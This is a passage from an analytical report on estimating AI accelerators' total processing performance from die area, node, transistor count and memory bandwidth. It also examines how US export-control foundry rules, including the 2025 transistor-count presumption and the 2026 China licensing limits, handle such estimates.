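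The same team's next design fits more compute into the same die area by changing how the clusters are connected. In Occamy, crossbars (central switches that connect every cluster to every other) take up 31% of the area of the compute section. The proposed successor, Ramora, replaces them with a mesh in which each cluster passes data to its neighbours. It has room for 33% more clusters and runs at an 11% higher clock. Scheffler and colleagues put the gain in compute density at 43%, with essentially the same clusters. A foundry estimating performance from area and node would give the two designs the same figure.

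### Process node

The node mainly determines how many transistors can fit into a square millimetre, and designers use that capacity to different degrees. The A100 and MI100 are both 7 nm chips from 2020, but the A100 has 66 million transistors per mm² and the MI100 has 34 million. On NVIDIA's 5 nm process, the RTX 4090 has 125 million per mm² and the H100 has 98 million. Memory cells, logic and input-output circuits pack to different densities, so a chip's overall density depends on its mix of the three. Companies may also count transistors in different ways.

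Chips on the same node can also differ widely in TPP, because the node does not determine what the transistors do. The seven 5 nm chips in the table, including the MI300X, which also has 6 nm parts, have TPPs from about 1,000 to 54,000. The four 7 nm accelerators have a much narrower range, from 2,954 to 4,992, but they all appeared within about two years and all get their TPP from 16-bit arithmetic.

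The node may still reach an R² of 0.74 among accelerators partly because it indicates how recent a chip is. Chips on 3 nm also tend to have several dies per package, wider matrix units and fast 8-bit or 4-bit formats, all of which raise TPP. A designer who put an old architecture on a new node would get the density gain without these other improvements. A foundry would find the node most useful for ruling out chips that are unlikely to have high TPP, since a die on a 28 nm process is a poor candidate for an H100-class product, but a die on 3 nm could be a phone processor.

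### Transistor count

Transistor count reflects both node and die area, and it tracks TPP most closely of the three. In the 14-chip sample, TPP rises roughly as transistor count to the power of 1.29, so doubling the transistors goes with about 2.4 times the TPP. If every chip got the same TPP from each transistor, the exponent would be 1. It is higher because the largest chips are also the newest, and newer chips get more TPP from each transistor.

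The scatter around the fit is large, even with an R² of 0.83. For a new accelerator with 80 billion transistors, the fit gives a TPP of about 13,000, with a 95% prediction range of roughly 2,900 to 61,000. That range should contain 19 out of 20 new chips if they resemble the sample, and it includes products on both sides of the 4,800 threshold. The H100 falls near the middle of the range. The H20, whose designer switched off 66 units and slowed the others, falls just below its lower end.

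Even without the H20, TPP per billion transistors varies more than fivefold, from 92 for the A100 to 503 for the MI455X. Age explains much of this, but the spread also appears within one generation. Google's TPU v4, made on the same node and in the same year as the A100, reaches 88% of its TPP with 41% of the transistors. That count is below the 30 billion transistors that US foundry rules use as a dividing line. The TPU is more specialised for neural networks, while NVIDIA also put 64-bit arithmetic for scientific computing and a good deal of general-purpose circuitry into the A100. The A100's disabled units account for little of the gap. With all 128 units enabled at the same clock speed, it would have a TPP of about 5,900, or 109 per billion transistors, compared with 200 for the TPU.

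AMD and NVIDIA designed very different chips in 2025 with similar numbers of transistors. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, AMD's MI355X has 1.12 times the B300's 16-bit rate and 63 times its 64-bit rate, but only about a seventh of its rate for 32-bit matrix arithmetic. The transistors AMD used for 64-bit arithmetic add nothing to the chip's TPP, which is calculated from its 6-bit rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues also describe a trade-off between ordinary and matrix circuits for space on the die, citing the B300 as an example. A transistor count does not show how the designer divided that space.

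### Density times area

Some engineers would consider it too pessimistic to say that TPP cannot be read directly from wafers or packages. *Wafer-scale Computing* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of chips that occupy most of a wafer, treats a chip's computing power as its total number of transistors, which is transistor density multiplied by area. On this view, computing power has grown through denser processes and larger chips, but growth is now slowing because density is harder to improve beyond 3 nm and area has reached the lithography limit. If the approximation were close enough, a foundry could estimate TPP from information it already has.

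Transistor count and total die area scale exactly with TPP in one case, when identical dies are added to a package and each has the same units enabled and runs at the same clock speed. Hu and colleagues describe Tesla's Dojo training tile, which joins 25 dies of 645 mm² each, for a total of 16,125 mm². Multiplying the TPP of one die by 25 would give the tile's TPP, but the figure for one die would have to come from a source other than its area.

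Comparing each chip with its successor shows how well the approximation holds across designs.

| Step | Growth in transistors | Growth in TPP |
|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 2.6× | 2.5× |
| TPU v3 to TPU v4 | 2.2× | 2.2× |
| MI100 to MI250X | 2.3× | 2.1× |
| H100 to B200 | 2.6× | 2.3× |
| A100 to H100 | 1.5× | 3.2× |
| MI250X to MI300X | 2.6× | 3.4× |
| B200 to B300 | 1.0× | 1.5× |
| MI300X to MI355X | 1.2× | 2.9× |
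| B300 to Rubin | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| MI355X to MI455X | 1.7× | 2.7× |

In the first four steps, TPP and the number of transistors grew by the same factor to within 13%. In the other six, TPP's growth factor was 1.3 to 2.4 times that of the transistor count. From the A100 to the H100, TPP grew by a factor of 3.17 because the H100 has 1.22 times as many enabled units, a clock about 1.3 times as fast, and twice the 16-bit operations per unit per cycle. None of these three factors can be derived from the transistor count.

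A close match between TPP and transistor count can mislead, as the step from the V100 to the A100 shows. NVIDIA doubled the operations per unit per cycle in that step, as it did again with the H100. TPP kept pace with transistor count only because the A100 had far more transistors than the V100 and ran at a lower clock. The two transistor counts could not have shown that TPP would track them in this step but not in the step from the A100 to the H100.

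Hu and colleagues' approximation works for scaling up a known design and as a rough description of growth over many years. Its errors are too large to determine whether an unfamiliar chip near a threshold falls above or below it. A foundry that had seen only the A100 and applied the rule to the H100 would have predicted a TPP of about 7,400, less than half the true value.

### Published regressions

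The largest published fit of this sort is in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which covers 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The study aimed to forecast when GPU progress would end, and it measured peak performance in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, excluding tensor cores, rather than TPP. Like the fits above, it used logarithms of both quantities.

| Variable in the model | R² |
|---|---|
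| GPU clock | 0.475 |
| Process size | 0.508 |
| Number of cores | 0.936 |
| Cores and process size | 0.950 |

"Cores" here means the small circuits that do ordinary arithmetic, of which an A100 has 6,912 enabled. The number of cores predicts 32-bit performance very well because that performance is essentially the core count times clock speed times two, and clock speeds haven't changed much in years. Process size alone explains about half the variation, though the sample runs over 15 years of shrinking transistors. Memory bandwidth also predicts performance better than process size does. The designer partly sets core count, the best predictor, after manufacture. Process size, which the foundry knows for certain, is a much weaker predictor.

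Epoch AI didn't report an R² for transistor count because it removed the count before fitting. It wanted variables that cause performance and regarded the count as a consequence of smaller transistors. Its data still give some idea of how well the count would have predicted performance. The number of transistors per core ranges from 600,000 to 40 million across all GPUs in the sample, and from 2.6 to 12 million among GPUs that researchers had used for leading machine-learning work. Even in the narrower group, two chips with the same number of transistors could differ more than fourfold in cores. On average, cores doubled every 2.70 years and transistors every 2.68, which supports the density-times-area view as a long-run trend.

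The combined model can be tried on the A100. Its coefficients are

log₁₀(operations per second) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

For the A100, with 6,912 cores and a 7 nm process, the model predicts 18.2 trillion operations per second, 7% below the published 19.5 trillion. At 32 bits, the predicted rate corresponds to a TPP of about 580. The A100's actual TPP is 4,992, more than eight times as high, because it comes from the tensor cores. The model predicts the rate it was built to predict well, but that rate has become a minor part of what an accelerator can do.

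A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Predicting GPU Performance* suggested replacing process size with transistor density, because node names no longer correspond to any physical dimension. Epoch AI acknowledged that process size is loosely defined, but found that it correlates closely with the smallest dimension of the transistor. Density would probably be a better variable for a foundry, which knows it precisely, but using it wouldn't account for the tensor cores that the model leaves out.

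Trend studies fit performance to time rather than to silicon, but comparing them shows that performance has grown much faster than transistor count. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted exponential growth to 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released up to 2025 and found that dense 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years, which is growth of about 130 times over ten years. At the pace in Epoch AI's sample, transistor count would grow 13 times over the same period. The tenfold gap is only a rough estimate because the samples and years differ. Matrix circuits and the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic account for much of it.

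These trends depend heavily on which chips are included. Del Sozzo and colleagues find annual growth of 62% for 16-bit arithmetic and put Epoch AI's figure at 36%. They attribute the difference partly to Epoch AI's broader mix of devices and partly to its separate treatment of tensor cores, which Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* also covers. Neither figure is wrong, but a foundry updating an old estimate of TPP per transistor would get very different answers depending on which one it used.

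### Known accelerators and unknown orders

All of the R² values above depend on which chips are in the sample. If the chips have nearly the same value of a variable, the sample can't show how much that variable matters, an effect called range restriction. This explains part of area's low R² among single-die accelerators, whose areas all lie between about 600 and 826 mm². A 50 mm² die couldn't match an H100, but the sample includes no die that small.

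For transistor count, the selection of chips has the opposite effect and makes the correlation look stronger than it would be for a foundry. All 14 chips in the fit are AI accelerators or close relatives, so their designers had already decided to devote a lot of silicon to matrix arithmetic. The fit leaves out chips with many transistors and little matrix arithmetic, which would weaken the correlation.

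Adding the RTX 4090 and the M1 Ultra to the accelerators lowers R² from 0.83 to 0.63. For the M1 Ultra's 114 billion transistors, the accelerator fit predicts a TPP of about 21,000, roughly 20 times the estimate in the table. Those transistors make up processor cores, graphics, cache, video circuits and much else. The M1 Ultra has over 40% more transistors than the H100 but about a fifteenth of its TPP.

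A larger database of the same sort wouldn't solve the problem. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* covers more than 180 accelerators, but it includes a chip only if someone trained a notable AI model on it, cloud companies rent it out for machine learning, or its maker clearly built it for that. It excludes general-purpose processors. The database is well suited to studying accelerators, and a correlation calculated from it would be more stable than one from 14 chips, but it would still only help estimate the TPP of a chip already known to be an AI accelerator. The regression on 1,948 GPUs covers a wider range because it includes GPUs of every class, but it too leaves out everything that isn't a GPU.

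A foundry with an unfamiliar order may not know whether the chip is an accelerator, since server processors, network switches and car chips can also have tens of billions of transistors. Before using the accelerator fit, it would need other evidence that the chip is one, such as the customer's business, the design file or a plan to attach high-bandwidth memory. Transistor count is more useful when it is low. A chip with 5 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 2,500 even if it matched the TPP per transistor of the MI455X, the highest in the table. A chip with 100 billion could have almost any TPP up to 50,000.

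### Chips designed around the thresholds

The relation between silicon and TPP also depends on designers' incentives. Before October 2022, a company that paid for a large die on an advanced node had no reason to limit its matrix performance. Export thresholds gave companies a reason, and the H20 was one of the resulting chips. The B300 has only 2.6 times as many transistors as the H20, but Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it has 23.6 times the TPP, using a slightly higher rate for the B300 than the table does.

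The performance-density rule strengthens this effect, because a larger die lowers performance density at a given TPP. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs a very large die to escape both tiers, whereas dies that large usually have a higher TPP. Fits based on older chips, or on chips sold without restriction, will be least reliable for products that companies tailor to the rules.

Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, examined how much freedom such designers have. They systematically varied the architectural parameters of a chip within the export limits and calculated how fast each design would run large language models. The best compliant designs were 4% faster than a restricted baseline chip at prefill, when the model processes the prompt, and 27% faster at decoding, when it generates the answer. A designer can therefore stay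 under the limits and still improve the performance that customers care about, mostly in decoding, which depends less on peak arithmetic.

Ning and Wentzlaff argue that rules should also limit particular architectural features, partly so that a gaming chip could be poor at AI by design rather than just labelled for gaming. When they combined such features with existing measures, the range of workload performance among designs with the same rating became up to 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical compute performance alone. That figure describes how well a rating predicts the speed of real AI work, not how well silicon predicts TPP, but it shows how loosely TPP is tied to useful performance. A foundry that estimates TPP from a transistor count and then uses that estimate to judge a chip's usefulness for AI adds the errors of both steps.

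The proposed features would also be harder for a manufacturer to check than area or node. To confirm an architectural limit, a foundry would need the designer's documentation or an analysis of the layout, and it would face the same technical and contractual obstacles as in counting multipliers.

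## Memory bandwidth as a predictor of TPP

The memory that goes beside the processor gives a packager evidence about TPP that a foundry usually lacks. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second a chip can move to and from that memory. It isn't part of the TPP formula, but accelerators with a high TPP usually have high bandwidth, because arithmetic circuits sit idle when data reach them too slowly.

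### Why the two rise together

Engineers describe this limit with the roofline relation:

attainable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a program does on each byte it reads from memory. The H100 SXM has a peak rate of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). When a language model writes an answer for one user, the chip reads the model's weights (its learned numbers) from memory for every word or word fragment, and uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. With 8-bit weights, that is two operations per byte. Bandwidth therefore limits the chip to 3.35 × 2 = 6.7 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak. If the chip serves 64 users at once, it uses each weight 64 times per read, and the limit rises to 429 trillion, or 22% of the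 peak. Only programs that do at least 591 operations per byte can reach the full rate.

Doubling the H100's tensor cores without improving its memory would not speed up either of these cases, so designers tend to improve both. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the top NVIDIA and AMD accelerators of each year have fairly similar bandwidths, since both companies use HBM. The memory generation therefore roughly indicates a chip's age, as the process node does.

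Arithmetic performance has grown much faster than memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth across NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs grew by 22.6% a year, compared with 62% for dense 16-bit arithmetic. At those rates, a packager that estimated TPP from bandwidth would have to raise its assumed ratio of TPP to bandwidth by about a third every year.

### What a packager can see

For a chip with HBM, bandwidth is a product of three factors:

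bandwidth = active stacks × interface width × data rate per pin ÷ 8

The interface width is the number of data connections per stack, which is 1,024 in every generation up to HBM3E and 2,048 in HBM4. The data rate is in gigabits per second (Gb/s), and dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. The H100 SXM has five active stacks running at about 5.23 Gb/s per pin:

5 × 1,024 × 5.23 ÷ 8 ≈ 3,350 GB/s, or 3.35 TB/s

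The packager knows how many memory stacks it mounts, and their part numbers give the memory generation and highest rated speed. It doesn't know the speed at which the stacks will run, because the designer chooses that and often sets it well below the rating. The HBM3 standard allows 6.4 Gb/s per pin, which would give the H100 4.1 TB/s of bandwidth, 22% more than it has. The overestimate is larger for the H200, whose six HBM3E stacks would deliver 7.1 TB/s at 9.2 Gb/s per pin, a speed that memory makers advertise, but NVIDIA lists 4.8 TB/s.

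The designer can also switch off a faulty memory stack after the final test, when the packager has already counted it. Someone who sees only the finished package knows even less about how many stacks are in use. Photographs of the H100 show six blocks of silicon around the processor, but only five are working memory.

Some chips use GDDR memory instead, which the board manufacturer solders around the package, so the packager sees no memory.

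A foundry can find the memory connections on the die, but they don't determine which memory the designer will attach. NVIDIA has sold the GH100 die with three generations of HBM:

| Product | Active stacks | Data rate per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 PCIe | 5 × HBM2e | 3.2 | 2.0 | 12,104 |
| H100 SXM | 5 × HBM3 | 5.2 | 3.35 | 15,832 |
| H100 NVL | 6 × HBM3 | 5.1 | 3.9 | ≈13,360 |
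| H20 | 6 × HBM3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 2,368 |
| H200 | 6 × HBM3E | 6.3 | 4.8 | 15,832 |

Within this family, bandwidth is almost useless for predicting TPP. The H100 NVL and the H20 have nearly the same bandwidth, but their TPPs differ by a factor of more than five.

### How much bandwidth adds to transistor count

The relation is much closer across different designs. The table gives the makers' published or announced bandwidth for the 14 accelerators in the earlier transistor-count fit.

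| Chip | Bandwidth (TB/s) | TPP per TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 0.9 | 2,200 |
| Google TPU v3 | 0.9 | 2,200 |
| NVIDIA A100 (40 GB) | 1.56 | 3,200 |
| AMD MI100 | 1.23 | 2,400 |
| Google TPU v4 | 1.2 | 3,700 |
| AMD MI250X | 3.28 | 1,900 |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 3.35 | 4,700 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 4.0 | 590 |
| AMD MI300X | 5.3 | 3,900 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 8 | 4,500 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 8 | 6,800 |
| AMD MI355X | 8 | 7,600 |
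| NVIDIA Rubin (preliminary) | 22 | 6,400 |
| AMD MI455X | 19.6 | 8,200 |

Fitting the logarithm of TPP to the logarithms of bandwidth and transistor count, separately and then together, gives these values of R²:

| Variables in the fit | All 14 chips | Without the H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor count | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Bandwidth | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.97 |

Adding memory bandwidth to transistor count as a predictor of TPP raises R² by only 0.04 across all 14 chips, which could easily be chance in such a small sample. The two variables mostly carry the same information, since a fit of one on the other has an R² of 0.93. For an accelerator with the H100's transistor count and bandwidth, the 95% prediction range for TPP is about 2,700 to 49,000, compared with about 2,900 to 61,000 using transistor count alone. Both ranges include the 4,800 threshold.

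The gain is much larger without the H20, where bandwidth explains about 60% of the variation that transistor count does not. But a packager would have had this same fit before NVIDIA designed the H20, and it greatly overestimates that chip's TPP. The true value is 2,368, while the fit predicts about 15,100 from transistor count alone and about 16,100 with bandwidth added. Bandwidth therefore helps most with chips whose designers had no reason to limit TPP, which are easier to classify.

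### Chips that break the relation

NVIDIA cut the H20's arithmetic but left all six memory connections in use, so the chip has 19% more bandwidth than the H100 SXM and about a seventh of its TPP. The roofline relation shows why such a chip is worth selling. With one user, memory bandwidth limits the H20 to 8 trillion operations per second and the H100 to 6.7 trillion. With 64 users, the H20 reaches its arithmetic peak of 296 trillion, which is 69% of the H100's ceiling for the same program. The H20 has the higher ceiling up to about 88 operations per byte, or 44 users in this example. The example counts only the reading of weights, but real systems also read stored data for each user's conversation.

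A designer working under a TPP limit therefore has good reason to spend more on memory. The compliant designs that Ning and Wentzlaff modelled also improved most at generating answers. If other companies build chips like the H20, high bandwidth will become a less reliable sign of high TPP among the chips closest to the thresholds.

Memory upgrades also weaken the relation between bandwidth and TPP, because memory makers often release faster stacks before a chip designer has a new processor ready. NVIDIA's 80 GB A100 has 31% more bandwidth than the original 40 GB version, and the H200 has 43% more than the H100, but TPP stayed the same in both cases. AMD's MI325X is likewise an MI300X with faster memory. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists it at 6 TB/s and a TPP of 20,800, compared with 5.3 TB/s and essentially the same TPP for the MI300X.

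General-purpose processors can also have HBM. Fujitsu's A64FX, the processor in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, has four HBM stacks and a bandwidth of about 1 TB/s, slightly more than the V100. Its peak of 3.4 trillion 64-bit operations per second gives a TPP of about 216, roughly a ninth of the V100's. The 14-chip bandwidth fit predicts a TPP of about 2,200.

Other designs don't place HBM next to the processor. Groq's first inference chip keeps its data in 230 MB of memory on the processor die. Groq lists 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 6,000, above the upper threshold. Tesla's D1, the die in the Dojo training tile, reaches 362 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 5,800. Its HBM sits on separate interface cards outside the tile. The roofline relation still applies to these chips if it uses the bandwidth of the on-chip memory, but a packager can't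 see that memory or measure its speed.

Bandwidth is therefore a weaker basis for an upper limit on TPP than transistor count. A low transistor count limits a die's possible TPP, but a chip in a package with no memory stacks can still exceed the threshold. Attached HBM is more useful as evidence of a chip's purpose. Because HBM is expensive, a large die with several stacks is much more likely to be an accelerator than a phone or car chip.

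### How US rules treat bandwidth

US rules have never used memory bandwidth as a substitute for TPP. The first version of entry 3A090, in October 2022, combined arithmetic performance with a threshold of 600 GB/s on the bandwidth of a chip's links to other chips. As Del Sozzo and colleagues describe, NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but otherwise nearly the same silicon as its existing chips. The 2023 revision dropped the link condition.

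A separate paragraph of the rules, 3A090.c, controls memory stacks sold on their own. According to the law firm Cleary, it covers HBM with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, and the Bureau of Industry and Security believes that all HBM in production exceeds this threshold. 3A090.c no longer applies once a manufacturer packages the stacks with a processor, and the package's status then depends on TPP and performance density.

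Memory bandwidth became a separate licensing criterion for processors in April 2025. NVIDIA disclosed that month that the US government now required a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip matching its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The H20's TPP was still too low for either tier of 3A090.

Under the January 2026 licensing policy for China, the Bureau of Industry and Security will review an application case by case only if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 GB/s. HBM and GDDR are both types of DRAM. The total includes DRAM outside the package, except remote memory whose traffic already counts towards the chip's link bandwidth. On-chip memory like Groq's isn't DRAM, so a chip that uses no other memory would automatically meet the bandwidth limit.

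*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains why both TPP and memory bandwidth matter. Higher TPP makes training faster and cheaper, while higher bandwidth allows larger models and more efficient use of each chip. The Bureau names the H200 and MI325X as examples of eligible chips. The H200 is about a quarter below each limit, and the MI325X is only 1% below the TPP limit and 8% below the bandwidth limit.

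Either limit can exclude a chip that the other would allow. A package with one of the B300's two dies and half its memory would have a TPP of 27,000 and a bandwidth of 4 TB/s, so it would exceed only the TPP limit. If NVIDIA cut the B200's TPP to 20,000 but kept its full memory, the same approach it took with the H20, the chip would exceed only the bandwidth limit, at 8 TB/s.

The exporter must also report link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, and the required laboratory test covers everything except peak power. Because the laboratory tests finished chips, it avoids the packager's problem that the advertised speed of memory stacks can overstate the product's bandwidth. At the advertised 9.2 Gb/s per pin, the H200's stacks would put it above the 6,500 GB/s limit, although the actual product is well below it.

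Quantity limits still use TPP alone. The January policy caps the aggregate TPP of a chip model exported to China at half that of the same model shipped to US customers. The November 2026 rule on remote access also counts aggregate TPP, so a data centre reaches the threshold with the same number of H200s as H100s, even though the H200 has faster memory.

The two January limits appear to remain in force, since neither the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster lists a change to them. The US government has approved many exports since December 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences granted through May 2026 for NVIDIA and AMD chips, although the records mark the chips as not yet shipped. The first H200s reached China by August, after the Chinese government gave its own approval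 (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

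## The transistor-count test in US foundry rules

A foundry can't determine which side of a threshold an unfamiliar chip is on from even the best statistical fit, but it still has to decide whether to ship the chip. Since 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has given foundries other criteria to use, mainly process node, transistor count and the presence of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It tightened the test in January 2025 and again in November 2026.

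### The warning sign of October 2023

The October 2023 rule that introduced today's two tiers also listed red flags for foundries, which are signs that an order may need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes Red Flag 19 as covering any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever the customer said about its performance. A foundry that finds a red flag must investigate and, if doubts remain, ask the Bureau for an opinion or apply for a licence, but the flag is not itself a licence requirement.

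Fifty billion was a sensible figure for chips like NVIDIA's A100, which has 54.2 billion transistors and is just above the upper performance threshold. More specialised chips need fewer transistors. Google's TPU v4 has only 22 billion, but its performance density puts it in the upper tier. Groq's first inference chip is also in the upper tier but has no HBM. Neither chip would have raised the flag. The H20 would have raised it, although it falls outside both tiers.

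In January 2025, the Bureau acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the TPP threshold, and that the red flag gave foundries no guidance on them. It also described how a customer could get around the flag by ordering dies with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors and hiring a separate packaging company to build them into a product above the performance limits. The foundry would not notice, because each die would match the order.

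### The presumption of January 2025

The January 2025 rule shifted the burden of proof. The Bureau now presumes that any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, belongs to the upper tier and is designed or marketed for data centres. Because of the data-centre presumption, the exemption for chips sold to other markets doesn't apply.

Only foundries and packagers have to apply the presumption, and it doesn't cover finished computers. In practice, it mostly affects shipments from a foundry to a chip designer or packager. Foundries and packagers can overcome it in three ways.

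The designer route depends on whether the chip's designer is "approved" or "authorised". The Bureau's initial list had 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and MediaTek, all vetted for matters such as ownership and compliance with export rules. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or in certain countries that cooperate with the US on export controls, and are neither located in nor owned from Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Their foundries must send the Bureau quarterly reports with a vetting form, product names and quantities. Since 13 April 2026, a designer counts as authorised only if it has also applied for approved status, and its authorised status ends 180 days after it applies.

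In the foundry route, the foundry must package the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. In the packager route, an approved OSAT packages the chip and attests to the same thing. The Bureau initially approved 24 OSATs.

The limit is higher in later years for packages without HBM:

| Shipment completed | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
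|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The Bureau's explanation of the rule doesn't mention 2028. Read literally, the rule would drop the limit without HBM back to 30 billion transistors for that year, which is probably a drafting slip.

According to the Bureau's explanation, the designer route relies on the approved designer's attestation of TPP and performance density rather than on a transistor count. The foundry still can't check the declared TPP, but unlike in 2023, the Bureau has vetted the company declaring it. The Bureau says designers from the eligible countries bring in the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most advanced chips, at least by value, never have to pass the transistor-count test.

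When the presumption took effect, a companion rule required a licence to send upper-tier chips anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the companion rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The presumption is still in force, but whether a presumed upper-tier chip needs a licence now depends on its destination and on where the companies receiving it are headquartered.

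### An estimate from node and area

The test uses an estimate instead of a real count:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

The rule defines transistor density as the number of transistors that can be fabricated per square millimetre on the process node. For a package with several dies, the aggregated count is the sum of the dies' estimated transistor counts. A foundry can calculate this with the packager's help, without analysing the design file.

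The formula uses the density a process can achieve, so it overestimates the transistor count of most chips. The M1 Ultra has about 133 million transistors per mm² on a 5 nm process, so that process can achieve at least that density. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, at a density of 98 million per mm². If its version of the process can achieve the same density as the M1 Ultra's, the formula would give an estimate of at least 108 billion.

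Using an estimate instead of the real transistor count can change the outcome of the test. AMD's MI100 has 25.6 billion transistors, which is under the limit. But its 750 mm² die is made on a 7 nm process, and the A100 shows that such a process can fit at least 66 million transistors per mm². The estimate is therefore at least 49 billion, and the MI100 fails. The TPU v4, with a real count of 22 billion, would also fail if its die is larger than about 460 mm². Google says only that the die is smaller than 600 mm².

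The Bureau's explanation doesn't include a list of densities or specify which kind of circuit to use, so two foundries could reach different figures for similar processes. Densities that real chips have reached at least give an upper bound on the die area that can pass:

| Node | Example chip | Density reached (millions per mm²) | Area at 30 billion | Area at 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | NVIDIA V100 | 26 | 1,160 mm² | 1,550 mm² |
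| 7 nm | NVIDIA A100 | 66 | 457 mm² | 610 mm² |
| 5 nm | Apple M1 Ultra | ≈133 | ≈226 mm² | ≈302 mm² |
| 3 nm | NVIDIA Rubin | ≈210 | ≈143 mm² | ≈190 mm² |

The true area limits are lower wherever a process can pack transistors more densely than the example chip does. Huawei's Kirin 990 5G, a 7 nm phone chip, reaches about 91 million transistors per mm², which lowers the 7 nm limit from 457 to about 330 mm². At the V100's 12 nm density, 30 billion transistors would need a larger die than lithography machines can print, so a single die at that density always passes the test.

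### A false alarm and a miss

Suppose a new company designs a desktop processor like Apple's M1 Ultra. Its two dies total about 860 mm² on a 5 nm process, for an estimated 114 billion transistors, nearly four times the 30 billion limit. The chip's TPP is about 1,000, too low for either tier, but no foundry or packager could truthfully attest that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, so the presumption would stand. The company would need to become an approved or authorised designer, or the foundry would need a licence wherever one is required for upper-tier chips. Apple doesn't have this problem because it is an approved designer and can rely on its declared TPP.

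The test would miss an H100 scaled down to a quarter of its size, with a quarter of its compute units, cache and memory connections. The die would measure 203.5 mm². At 133 million transistors per mm², its estimated transistor count would be 27 billion, so the chip would pass even with HBM in the package. Its TPP would be 15,832 / 4, or 3,958, and its performance density would still be 19.4. Those figures would put it in the upper tier, which starts at a TPP of 1,600 for chips with this performance density.

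Some circuits in a real design wouldn't shrink in proportion, but the quarter-size chip could lose more than half of its TPP and still be in the upper tier. It would legally need the same licences as any other upper-tier chip, because overcoming the presumption doesn't change the chip's performance, but the foundry would have no sign of a problem.

Groq's first chip, which has a TPP of 6,000, shows that a large commercial chip can also pass the test. It measures 25 by 29 mm, or 725 mm², and is made on a 14 nm process. At the V100's transistor density, it would have about 19 billion transistors. It would exceed 30 billion only if its density were above 41 million per mm².

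The January 2025 rule addresses the split-packaging problem. Two of the quarter-size H100 dies in one package would have an aggregated transistor count of 54 billion, so neither the foundry nor an approved OSAT could clear them. A buyer could still avoid detection by keeping the dies in separate packages and connecting them on circuit boards, but this is slower and costs more.

The Bureau considers a chip below the limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. That judgement holds up well for chips with the A100's TPP per transistor, but less well for newer ones:

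| If TPP per transistor matches | Transistors needed for a TPP of 4,800 | TPP at 30 billion | TPP at 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 52 billion | 2,800 | 3,700 |
| H100 (2022) | 24 billion | 5,900 | 7,900 |
| Rubin (2026, preliminary) | 11.5 billion | 12,500 | 16,700 |

These figures use actual transistor counts. The regulatory estimate is usually higher, so a chip that passes will normally have somewhat fewer transistors than the limit allows.

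The scheduled increases go in the opposite direction from this trend. In 2029, a chip without HBM could have 40 billion transistors and, at Rubin's ratio, more TPP than an H100. The increases make sense for ordinary processors, which also gain transistors every year and would otherwise set off more false alarms, but a single threshold can't follow both trends.

### The industry's objections

In March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the Bureau for several exemptions. Some of its objections come from the rule's wording, while others concern how much risk the Bureau should accept.

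One of the association's requests was that the Bureau exclude dummy transistors from the count. These are non-working structures that chipmakers add so that etching and polishing proceed evenly across a wafer. Excluding them would make no difference under the formula, which gives a die of a given area and node the same estimate with or without them. The association could have objected more broadly that the formula treats every square millimetre as if it were packed with transistors. For the H100, this puts the estimate at least 28 billion above the real count.

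The association also pointed out that if a chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it can ship the wafers. But the attestation concerns the final package, which doesn't exist until the OSAT has received the wafers and packaged the chips. The association said an accurate attestation was impossible at that stage and asked the Bureau to waive the requirement when the foundry ships to an approved OSAT.

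Under the rule, the estimate needs only the node, the die areas and the number of dies per package, and the Bureau expected foundries and OSATs to exchange this information. An OSAT with the customer's package drawings could therefore calculate the estimate in advance, but it can't guarantee that the customer will keep to the plan. If the customer later adds a second die, the attestation that cleared the wafers will be wrong, and only the OSAT will know.

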